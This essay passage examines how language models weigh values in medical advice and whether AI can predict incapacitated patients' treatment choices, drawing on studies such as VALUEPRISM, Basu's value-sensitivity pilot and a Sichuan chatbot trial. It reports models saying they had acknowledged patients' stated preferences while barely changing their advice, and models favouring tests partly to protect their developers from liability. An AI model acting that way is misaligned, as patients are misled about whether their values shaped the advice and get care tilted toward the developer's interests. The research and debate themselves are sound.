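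Measuring people's values can also change what they choose, as one experiment shows. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 Dutch people who had had other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, which offered about the same chance of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group did nothing more, another ranked six features of treatment by importance, and a third compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments. The program for the third group used each person's earlier answers to pick pairs they would value almost equally, then told them which features mattered most to them.

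The people who compared pairs were more likely to prefer the treatment that matched their values, but they didn't feel any clearer about those values. Among people who were confident with numbers, the exercise made the decision feel harder. It also shifted the group's preferences towards surgery. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average was 5.0, compared with 6.3 among people who did no exercise. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the scores and the discussion both point to surgery.)

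Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have drawn attention to the main advantage of surgery, greater certainty that the cancer is gone. If so, the exercise helped people notice something they cared about. But it may simply have made one feature more prominent, as framing does. The measure of congruence cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It was also rough, because the researchers devised it after collecting the data and worked out people's values differently in different groups.

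Value congruence also rests on the assumption that when a patient's choice conflicts with her questionnaire answers, the choice is wrong. The patient whose weight is 0.6 may ask for chemotherapy anyway because she believes it will cure her, or because her family has pressed her into it. But she may also have a daughter getting married in ten months, and with comfort care she would probably not live to see the wedding. A value per month can't express that reason. Her doctor can't learn from a formula which explanation is true, but the mismatch is a good reason to ask her.

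## What values do language models bring to medical advice?

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments by a single statistic, which critics could name and object to. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to inspect. They give medical advice in ordinary sentences and contain no list of how much longer life, comfort or cost should count, so researchers have to infer a model's priorities from its advice.

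Yu, Healey and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (2024), using GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Their case was a 14-year-old boy who was shorter than about nine in ten boys his age. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a test, which is low by the American cut-off of 10 but normal by the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with little or no gain in height. They asked GPT-4 about the boy three times, instructing it to answer as his doctor, his insurer and his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended the hormone when answering as a specialist and gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when answering as an insurer.

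A hospital or an insurer can give a model standing instructions of this kind that the patient never sees. A model without such instructions still has default priorities, which come partly from its training. Developers pay people to write sample answers and to rank the model's own answers, then adjust the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. None of them had to decide how much a month on chemotherapy is worth, but people who prefer one style of medical answer over another can settle such questions without anyone noticing.

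### Inferring values from choices

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built VALUEPRISM, a test to measure these defaults. It contains 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable but incompatible recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital by force. Doing so promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A language model drafted the cases from published ones. Doctors then rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed and edited about half of those they kept.

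Twenty-five American doctors chose a recommendation for each case. Twelve models answered each case ten times, in the role of an experienced doctor advising a patient. Neither the doctors nor the models were given the list of principles each option was supposed to promote or violate.

To infer priorities from these choices, Chandak and colleagues score each option +1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. They then subtract the second option's scores from the first's, which gives a difference *d* for each of the four principles, and look for the weights *w* that best fit the choices:

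log-odds of choosing the first option = *w*(autonomy) × *d*(autonomy) + *w*(beneficence) × *d*(beneficence) + *w*(nonmaleficence) × *d*(nonmaleficence) + *w*(justice) × *d*(justice)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of how often a model chooses the first option divided by how often it chooses the second. Suppose the first option respects a patient's refusal of treatment, which promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the second does the reverse. The differences between the options are then +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. A model that chooses the first option nine times out of ten has log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, so its weight for autonomy is about 1.1 higher than its weight for beneficence. One case is enough to estimate only that gap, but 50 cases with different conflicts are enough to estimate all four weights.

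Chandak and colleagues then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula they calibrated on 500 simulated decision-makers with known priorities. The conversion magnifies small differences. If autonomy's weight is 0.5 higher than beneficence's, its share is nearly seven times as large. Yet in a case where the options differ by one point on each of those two principles, a model with these weights would favour autonomy only 62% of the time. The shares are therefore better for comparing decision-makers than for measuring how much more one principle counts than another.

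### Divided doctors and consistent models

The doctors disagreed strongly. Their agreement was 0.244 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation.

Chandak and colleagues also measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The median for the doctors was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so each of them gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the doctors. Even when the researchers removed the instruction to pick an option, about 99% of the answers recommended one.

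The doctors' median measures disagreement among 25 people, while the models' median measures how often a single model changes its answer. Each doctor answered each case only once, and might have been just as consistent as a model if asked ten times, so the result doesn't show that models are more rigid than doctors. But it does mean that a patient who asks a model again will rarely learn that another answer was reasonable.

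The priorities of eight of the twelve models were within the range of the doctors'. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, were further from the doctors' pooled result than 95% of individual doctors were. Autonomy had a share of only 6.1% to 12.8% in these four models' choices, compared with 43.7% in the doctors' pooled choices. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the study. The models differed from each other about as much as the doctors did, with an average distance of 0.100 between two models and 0.114 between two doctors. That gap could easily be due to chance, but with so few models and doctors, the study could also have missed a real difference.

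All of these shares depend on judgments about which principles each option promotes or violates. Eight doctors labelled the cases again without seeing the original labels, and any two agreed only 59% of the time. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, not about whether the option promoted or violated that principle. With the new labels, only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four. The ranking of models by their distance from the doctors changed much less, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest away. The finding that some models differ sharply from these doctors is therefore more secure than any claim about what a particular model values most.

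The doctors were volunteers, mainly from American academic hospitals, so another panel might have produced a different range. More fundamentally, doctors' priorities are not the right standard for a choice that belongs to the patient. Those priorities also include those of the "cowboys" in the study by Cutler and colleagues, who recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines.

### Does the advice change when the patient's values do?

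A model's default matters less if its advice changes when patients say what they want. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Sanjay Basu (2026) tested this with four models and two cases, a patient having chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received both cases in 13 versions, one with no stated preference and 12 with different preferences, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. In each of the 104 trials, the model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

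Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 3.5 on average, DeepSeek-R1 3.0, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro 2.0. When the patient did state a preference, the models recorded in every answer that they had acknowledged it. But their average ratings moved by only about half a point (Gemini 3 Pro, 0.13 of the four-point range) to one point (DeepSeek-R1, 0.27). Basu also checked the direction of the change for the eight statements that clearly called for more or less aggressive advice. DeepSeek-R1's advice always moved in the right direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's only 62.5% of the time.

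A small change in advice is not always a fault. A model whose default is 2 can become only one point less aggressive, so it can't use the full range. Some advice also shouldn't depend on preferences. Both women in the mammogram example should have the biopsy when their risk is 60%, and somebody with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they think about side effects. To know how much the advice should have changed, Basu would have needed doctors or patients to judge each answer. In the study, which Basu describes as a pilot, the models instead rated their own advice once per trial, on a scale that nobody had checked against doctors' judgments.

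The study is still a good reason not to treat an acknowledgement of the patient's values as evidence that they affected the advice. VALUEPRISM supports the same conclusion. The models' written answers covered most of the principles on both sides of each dilemma, but the models repeatedly recommended the same option. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the value-laden details of the cases, three models changed their recommendations 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when only the wording changed. The models were responding to values, but in most cases not enough to change the recommendation. A doctor can check a particular answer by asking the question again with the patient's preference reversed. If the recommendation stays the same, either the medical facts determine the answer or the model has failed to take the preference into account.

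Basu used the heart case to test six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive. Only two improved the direction of its changes. One required the model to score every treatment against the patient's values, and the other required it to disclose its own default priorities. Each raised the proportion of correct changes from 50% to 62.5%, a difference of one statement in eight, which could be due to chance. Telling the model to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced how much its advice changed.

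### Newer models and different dilemmas

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures describe older versions, not the chatbots that patients use now. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether 12 models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, follow professional rules. In medical scenarios about autonomy, the models' recommended actions matched the rules 95.8% of the time. In one type of scenario, a competent person chooses an inferior option, so the high score suggests that models usually respect the right to make mistakes. But the score is weak evidence of how they weigh one reasonable treatment against another, because a model could respect every refusal of docetaxel and still recommend the drug to everyone who asked.

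The more recent *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) found less variety between models than VALUEPRISM did. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. All 11 favoured justice over the other three principles, and they mostly took justice to mean equal shares rather than priority for the patients in greatest need.

The models' choices also depended on who would make the final decision. They favoured justice when the case mentioned a committee, but moved towards beneficence when clinicians would decide and towards autonomy when the patient would. Committees decided in about 60% of the cases, which may explain much of the overall preference for justice. The two studies therefore don't necessarily conflict, because models may respond similarly to an institutional setting and still differ about what to do for an individual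 patient. GPT-4 needed an explicit instruction to answer as an insurer, but in these cases mentioning a committee was enough to change the advice.

### One adviser for many patients

A doctor with unusual priorities affects a few thousand patients, but about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI estimate cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Chandak and colleagues warn of a "deployment monoculture", in which one model becomes the default source of advice and applies the same priorities to everyone. The differences they found between models don't prevent this, because a patient usually consults only the model that her hospital or phone provides.

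If a case splits the panel of doctors 18 to 7, a patient who consults two of them at random has a 2 × (18/25) × (7/24) = 42% chance of hearing different recommendations. If she asked the same model twice, she would probably get the same answer. Disagreement between doctors can alert her that the choice is open, and she might lose that signal by relying on the model. The disagreement isn't valuable in itself, since much of it comes from habit.

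In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics exaggerate the dangers of everyone using one algorithm. They concentrate on hiring, where critics usually fear that software used by every employer will shut the same people out of all jobs. They reply that an applicant who narrowly misses one job is next in line for another, and that the number of people left without work depends on the number of jobs. This reply doesn't apply to treatment advice, because wrongly steering one patient towards chemotherapy doesn't make a model more likely to recommend comfort care to the next.

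Hedden and Raghavan also describe a situation closer to medicine, in which everyone is free to choose any option and picks whichever has the best results so far. They prove that, over a long enough time, people who all share the same information are less likely to discover the best option than people in separate groups. A few unlucky early results can put everybody off a good option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In practice, a little variety in what people choose can prevent this. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that bias is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. That is an advantage over doctors' unwritten habits if somebody looks for the bias and has the power to correct it.

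### Labels and panels

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would disclose a medical AI system's priorities much as a food label lists nutrients. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* gives saving costs, patient autonomy and aggressive treatment as examples of what a tool might favour. A label would separate priorities about money and resources from those about an individual patient's care. For instance, a hospital that earns a fee for each scan and an insurer that pays for it might set up their systems to give opposite but defensible advice about the same man's back pain.

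Labels would help a hospital choose between systems, but the studies above suggest they would be hard to write. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for Basu's heart patient and 3 for the cancer patient, so a single figure would mislead at least one of them. The models' priorities changed with the decision-maker in the rare-disease cases, and the order of principles changed with the labels in VALUEPRISM. A label would also go out of date whenever the developer updated the model. A reader would probably learn more from a label that showed how a model advised on several familiar cases, next to the choices of doctors and patients, than from a percentage for autonomy. Much of the evidence about models' values comes from a group that includes the labels' main proponent, Kohane, who co-wrote the growth hormone paper, VALUEPRISM and the rare-disease study.

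Another response is to put the same question to several models. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a panel of models with different priorities could expose doctors to more points of view, but they warn that deciding which models to include and how to count their votes is itself a value judgment. If seven models recommended chemotherapy and five recommended comfort care, reporting only the majority's answer would hide the disagreement that the panel was meant to reveal. Even the full split would mostly reflect differences between developers, and it might not include the patient's own priorities. A panel also cannot reveal a preference that all its models have in common, such as the preference for equal shares in the rare-disease study.

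### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues (2024) described three ways for a model to serve people with different values. A survey of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), presents these approaches as alternatives to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of views that people consider acceptable in public debate.

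| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What it does for a patient asking about docetaxel |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out the range of reasonable answers | Explains why some patients take the drug and others choose palliative care alone |
| Steerable | Answers from a particular point of view on request | Recommends the option that fits the values she has stated |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a given population would | Recommends the drug in 60 conversations out of 100, if 60% of informed patients would take it |

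Matching the distribution of choices in a population is a poor way to advise individuals. Suppose 60 patients in 100 would choose docetaxel, and a model recommended it to 60 of them at random and the alternative to the other 40. Its advice would match the choices of 52 patients on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), whereas recommending docetaxel to everyone would match 60. Matching a population makes more sense when a model is predicting survey results or telling a patient how others have chosen.

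An Overton answer suits a preference-sensitive decision because it leaves the choice with the patient. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, as the doctor did in *McCulloch*. The models in VALUEPRISM came fairly close to an Overton answer in their explanations, but then recommended one option. A patient who has asked for a recommendation may want that, but she should hear that other doctors would have given a different one.

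Steerable pluralism is closest to the value-flexible systems that McDougall called for. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of steering by giving ten freely downloadable models written ethical policies to follow. On clinical dilemmas, eight of the ten scored best overall with a policy drawn from World Health Organization guidance, which stresses autonomy and fair access. That policy raised one small model's autonomy score from 1.41 to 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered another model's from 1.52 to 1.26. An instruction to "first, do no harm" lowered the autonomy scores of several models. Other language models scored the answers, largely on how well each one discussed the patient's right to decide. Given Basu's results, a change in these scores doesn't prove that the recommendations changed.

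Giving models examples to follow can have equally uneven effects. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment in which Kohane judged which of two patients should take priority and compared his decisions with those of three models. After he showed the models some of his decisions as a guide, GPT-4 agreed with him more often and Claude less. A developer would therefore need to test each steering method on each model. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds that models can reach similar answers while following an organisation's decision policy to very different degrees, so a test of the answers alone may miss this difference.

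An insurer can steer GPT-4 by giving it an instruction, and a patient can steer it by saying what she cares about. Better steering makes both more effective. The patient can benefit only if her instructions take priority over the insurer's, or if she at least knows what the insurer's instructions are.

### Does a model's leaning change patients' care?

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of 11,666 outpatient visits that Chen and colleagues ran at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Patients received a link to a medical chatbot before about half of the visits, and 17% of those offered it used it. The chatbot's advice clearly favoured tests. It recommended them without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine.

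Patients' care moved in the same direction. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Chen and colleagues estimate that for patients who used it, prescriptions fell by 27 points and testing rose by 16. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that patients brought the chatbot's advice to the consultation.

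Chen and colleagues found the same leaning in six other models, including GPT-5.5. When sent the patients' first messages, all six recommended tests without caution far more often than medicines. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models also recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to developers' fear of legal liability. A company risks a lawsuit if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for a needless test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim of its models' behaviour. The models' caution about medicines also varied a great deal between developers, which would be surprising if it simply followed the medical evidence.

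The trial compared patients who had the chatbot with patients who had none, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's leaning from the effect of arriving better prepared. Some patients may have avoided antibiotics they didn't need, and others may have missed a drug that would have helped. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know whether patients were better off overall. They studied ordinary outpatients. Someone with advanced cancer who has several long conversations with a specialist may be harder to influence, or may be easier to influence because they are frightened. To find out, researchers could ask such patients what matters to them, randomly assign them to models with opposite leanings, and check whether the treatments they choose match their stated priorities.

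## Can a machine predict what an incapacitated patient would choose?

Patients who are unconscious or have advanced dementia can't object when a model's advice doesn't suit them, so somebody else has to decide. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Stacey Kusterbeck of Relias Media that, by some estimates, someone other than the patient makes more than three-quarters of end-of-life decisions.

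The person who decides for an incapacitated patient is called a surrogate, and is often a close relative. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the surrogate would want something different. When nobody can work out what the patient would have chosen, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests.

Most people seem to accept this standard, though not completely. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024) summarises an experiment that asked what a surrogate should do for an elderly patient with a physical impairment. Of the respondents, 72% favoured life-extending care when nobody knew the patient's wishes, 92% when the patient had wanted such care, and 23% when the patient had preferred comfort. Respondents were therefore more likely to override a wish for comfort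 (23%) than a wish for longer life (at most 8%).

Substituted judgment, like GRADE's rule for strong recommendations, replaces a question about what is best with a factual question about what somebody would choose. Whether an unconscious woman ought to have dialysis depends on values, but it seems that a relative or a machine could be right or wrong about whether she would have accepted it.

### How often are relatives right?

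*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. In one study, patients imagined having a major stroke followed by months in a coma on a breathing machine, and said whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped. Their surrogates separately predicted what they would say.

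Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than relatives who had the role by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve surrogates' accuracy. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, add that doctors were even less accurate than surrogates in several studies.

An accuracy of 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a stranger would guess correctly. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, someone who predicted refusal every time would be right 70% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues tested an only slightly more complicated rule, which predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. The rule came from surveys of Americans, including one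 in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule did as well as the people who knew the patients best, although the only information it used about each patient was the prognosis.

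The rule and the relatives probably don't make mistakes about the same patients, though. Suppose 78 people in 100 would refuse a ventilator in some condition and 22 would accept it. The rule is wrong about all 22. Relatives who are equally accurate overall are also wrong about 22 people, but most likely some from each group. A woman with unusual wishes therefore has good reason to prefer her daughter's judgment to the rule.

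### From surveys to personal models

Annette Rid and Wendler developed this idea in 2014 into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. They proposed surveying a large number of people about hypothetical treatments and using software to look for links between their answers and characteristics such as age, sex and religion. The software would then estimate the probability that a particular patient would have wanted a treatment.

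In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and others proposed a version tailored to the individual patient. Developers would take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on one person's emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and perhaps social media posts. This extra training, called fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to write what that person would write. Doctors could then ask it which treatment the patient would choose. In *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), Ferrario calls the competition to build ever more personal predictors a "race for Px".

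In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) proposes a patient preference retriever, software that would search a person's messages and documents without predicting what they would choose. It would cut these texts into short passages, each with its date and source, and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software would then turn the doctor's question into two opposite statements, such as "I want to be kept alive with severe brain damage" and "I do not want to be kept alive with severe brain damage". It would find the passages closest in meaning to each statement and show them to the family word for word.

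| Design | What it works from | What the family sees |
|---|---|---|
| Population predictor | Survey answers from people with similar characteristics | How likely the patient is to have wanted the treatment |
| Personalised predictor | A language model tuned on the patient's own writing and records | A predicted choice, perhaps with reasons |
| Retriever | The same writing and records, without tuning a model on them | Dated quotations for and against the treatment |

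### What the tests found

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Jox and colleagues built three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. One model used demographic data, another used information that hospital records are likely to contain, and the third used richer information about each person's preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until they had tested it on everyone.

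All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, including the one that used only demographic data. The best model was 70.6% accurate. The study covered only one treatment, though, and 70.6% would be unimpressive if, say, 70% of people gave the same answer.

Language models have reached similar figures on choices between treatments. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of them. Its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers from a patient to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes a similar test on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers came from data on real patients' choices about cancer care. The treatments differed in survival, cost and how far they limited a patient's health. GPT-4 was least reliable when the options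 were closely matched, which is when a family would most want help.

More information about a person doesn't necessarily help a language model predict their choices. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that describing people in more detail fails to make models faithful to them as individuals. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, models that saw 20 of a person's decisions about kidney patients showed little or no consistent improvement at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models did not use well.

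Even an accurate model would improve decisions only to the extent that surrogates followed it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model correctly predicted 80% of patients' choices, surrogates alone predicted 56%, and surrogates who had seen the model's predictions managed 62%. Seeing the predictions would have closed only 6 points, or a quarter, of the 24-point gap between surrogates and the model. Families who made the final decision would still make most of the mistakes they would have made without it.

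In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore trained a program based on GPT-4o to make treatment recommendations on their behalf. They told it what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want CPR before seeing the program's recommendation. They agreed with it in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

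That figure overstates how well the program predicted people's choices. In nine of the 65 cases, the person had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the program's reasons. The program matched people's first choices in only 56 cases, or 74.7%. A crude rule that recommended CPR in the two milder scenarios and advised against it in the three more serious ones would have matched 53, or 70.7%, though such a rule is easier to pick after seeing the answers. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, which describes a predictor under development in Singapore, gives 86.7% as the agreement between people and an early prototype, apparently from this study, but doesn't mention that some people changed their minds.

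Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished a prototype of their own when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They draw hope from a study in which language models used long interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to survey questions. The models matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched only 68%. Earp and colleagues write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, while the 68% accuracy reported for surrogates is not. The survey questions were also not about medical treatment.

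### Why nobody can check the cases that matter most

All these tests used people who could say what they wanted, unlike the patients who need a predictor. Earp and colleagues accept that this makes any method of substituted judgment, human or artificial, very hard to validate. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and nobody can ask her if she dies or never recovers capacity. Even if she does recover, her illness may have changed what she would choose.

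The missing evidence also hides one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose a predictor is used for 100 unconscious patients and doctors follow it every time. It predicts that 50 would refuse life support and 50 would accept it, and it is wrong about 15 in each group. All 50 in the first group die, including the 15 who would have wanted treatment. In the second group, suppose 20 recover, six of whom would have refused. The hospital can discover at most those six mistakes, all cases of too much treatment. If developers corrected the predictor using only this feedback, it would predict refusal more often, and doctors would let more patients die.

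Even those six could be hard to count, because some may be glad to be alive and sincerely believe they would have accepted treatment. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions from earlier data with what those people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards. This would be better than relying on healthy volunteers, but it would still leave out everyone who doesn't recover.

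In all of Meehl's comparisons of experts and formulas, predictions could be scored against a recorded outcome. A prediction of what an incapacitated patient would choose may sometimes have no single correct answer, even in principle, because a patient torn between two reasonable options might have chosen either. A model trained only on yes-or-no answers will still give a single answer in such cases.

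Researchers also need to decide whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values, a question raised by the philosopher Ben Schwan. Earp and colleagues favor the choice that fits her values. If a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse a drug she needed, they don't think doctors should withhold it now that she is unconscious.

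That is sensible for needles, but it creates two problems. First, the tests score predictors against the choices people state, so a high score does not show that a predictor meets this aim. Second, someone must decide which of a patient's choices come from fear and which express her values. Refusing chemotherapy because of the nausea could be either. A capable patient has the right to make an unwise decision, and a predictor that corrected her choices could take that right away without anyone noticing.

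### The wrong kind of evidence

Some critics would object to the population predictor even if it were accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. They think it would be strong evidence that he would refuse antibiotics if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in that condition. The critics reply that this is evidence about other men, whose reasons and values may have been quite different from his, and that a decision based on it does not respect him as the person he was.

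The objection is more pressing when the data reflect patients' mistrust of medicine. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this partly to historical mistrust. A predictor trained on those orders would treat the effects of mistrust as a preference for resuscitation. A Black woman who trusted her doctors and did not want CPR might then receive it because other patients had reason to distrust their doctors.

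But relatives use general evidence too. A son who has never discussed ventilators with his mother may reason that most women her age wouldn't want one. If a statistic is the best evidence available, ignoring it makes a decision against her wishes more likely, which seems a poor way to respect her. The objection to general evidence is stronger as a reason to look for individual evidence first, and to tell the family when there isn't any.

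Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that even if general evidence had no place in substituted judgment, predictors could still help with decisions about a patient's best interests, which are common in intensive care. They expect predictors to make these decisions more accurate, consistent and quick. Using general evidence is less controversial here. But it is hard to say whether such a decision is accurate, because that depends on a view of what makes the patient's life good, and decisions can be consistent but wrong.

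### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Earp and colleagues designed the personalised predictor to meet the objection about evidence, but Marchegiani argues that it can't. If a patient's writing contains relevant evidence of what she wanted, someone can read it, so the predictor is unnecessary. If the writing contains no such evidence, the predictor relies on patterns from its general training and is unhelpful. It may also mislead the family, because they will assume that the output of a model tuned on her own words reflects something about her.

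Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be permanently paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than paralysis, severe brain damage and life on a machine. A predictor might correctly report that she would refuse life support. But the message is better evidence, because her family can see when and to whom she wrote it, and judge whether she was serious. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the predictor would still give an answer, worded just as confidently.

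In the most realistic version of the case, the evidence conflicts. For years Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin. Recently she confessed her doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they wanted to hear. Fine-tuning tends to reproduce whatever appears most often, so a model fine-tuned on her words would probably repeat the old view, while a retriever would show both the old view and the doubts.

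Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects different parts of its training. They add that a language model can give reasons for its prediction, such as a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. Marchegiani replies that nobody can currently trace a tuned model's output reliably to the text behind it, so the email may not have influenced the prediction. A program could at least search for the email and show it, which would combine the two designs.

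A pattern across many choices may be informative even when no single choice is, but the dilemma treats useful evidence as something a person can find and read. None of the 20 decisions in the kidney study stated what the person would do in the next case, yet a small network could predict it fairly well. In reply to a version of this point, Marchegiani argues that patients would do better to spend the time on an advance directive than on answering such questions. That may be true, but no directive covers every situation, and somebody will have to extend the answers to a case that nobody foresaw.

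The retriever also depends on the people who read its results. Surrogates who had discussed a patient's wishes with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't, so reading old messages may not help. Exact quotations would help if families remember conversations badly, but not if they are bad at applying what they know. Marchegiani presents the retriever as a design that still needs testing, and accepts that a personalised predictor might be more accurate. She thinks the predictor would have to be much more accurate to make up for the loss of transparency.

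A retriever also involves judgment, because sorting the quotations gives the family an interpretation of them before they start reading. In Marchegiani's sample results, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears among the signs that she might refuse life support, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" among the signs that she might want it. Neither conclusion follows, since many organ donors would want every chance of survival and plenty of religious people would decline a ventilator.

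The loss of privacy is greater too, as Marchegiani acknowledges. A search for Alice's views on paralysis could show her husband messages about an affair, or her friends' secrets. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

### Is a correct prediction enough?

Even if a program predicted every patient's choice correctly, the philosopher Marco Annoni would deny that following it respects the patient's autonomy, because autonomy includes taking part in the decision as well as getting the right result. Similarly, a wife may not fill in her husband's ballot, even if she knows exactly how he would vote. For Annoni, a preference has the authority of a decision only if the patient expressed it in an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive, whereas a remark in an email is usually just a sign of her attitudes.

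Earp and colleagues accept that predicting a patient's choice is not the same as involving her in the decision, but they reply that a predictor based on her own words still connects the decision to the values she held. The ballot comparison also fails in an important way, because a husband who can't vote goes without a vote, while an unconscious patient will either be treated or go untreated, and she can't take part in either decision. A choice that fits her values is surely better than one that doesn't.

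Annoni's argument is more persuasive about who should decide than about what they should consider. An accurate prediction is very good evidence of what a surrogate ought to choose, but it doesn't give the program, or the hospital that bought it, the authority to make the choice.

The difference matters most when a patient has named a surrogate. A woman who appoints her husband may know that he will sometimes guess wrong but want him to decide anyway, because she trusts him or thinks he will have to live with the result. If the hospital follows a more accurate program instead, it may honour her likely wish about a ventilator but override her decision to appoint him. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decisions get made or about who makes them, and the answer must differ from one patient to another. However, Wendler estimates that only about 20% of people have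 named a surrogate.

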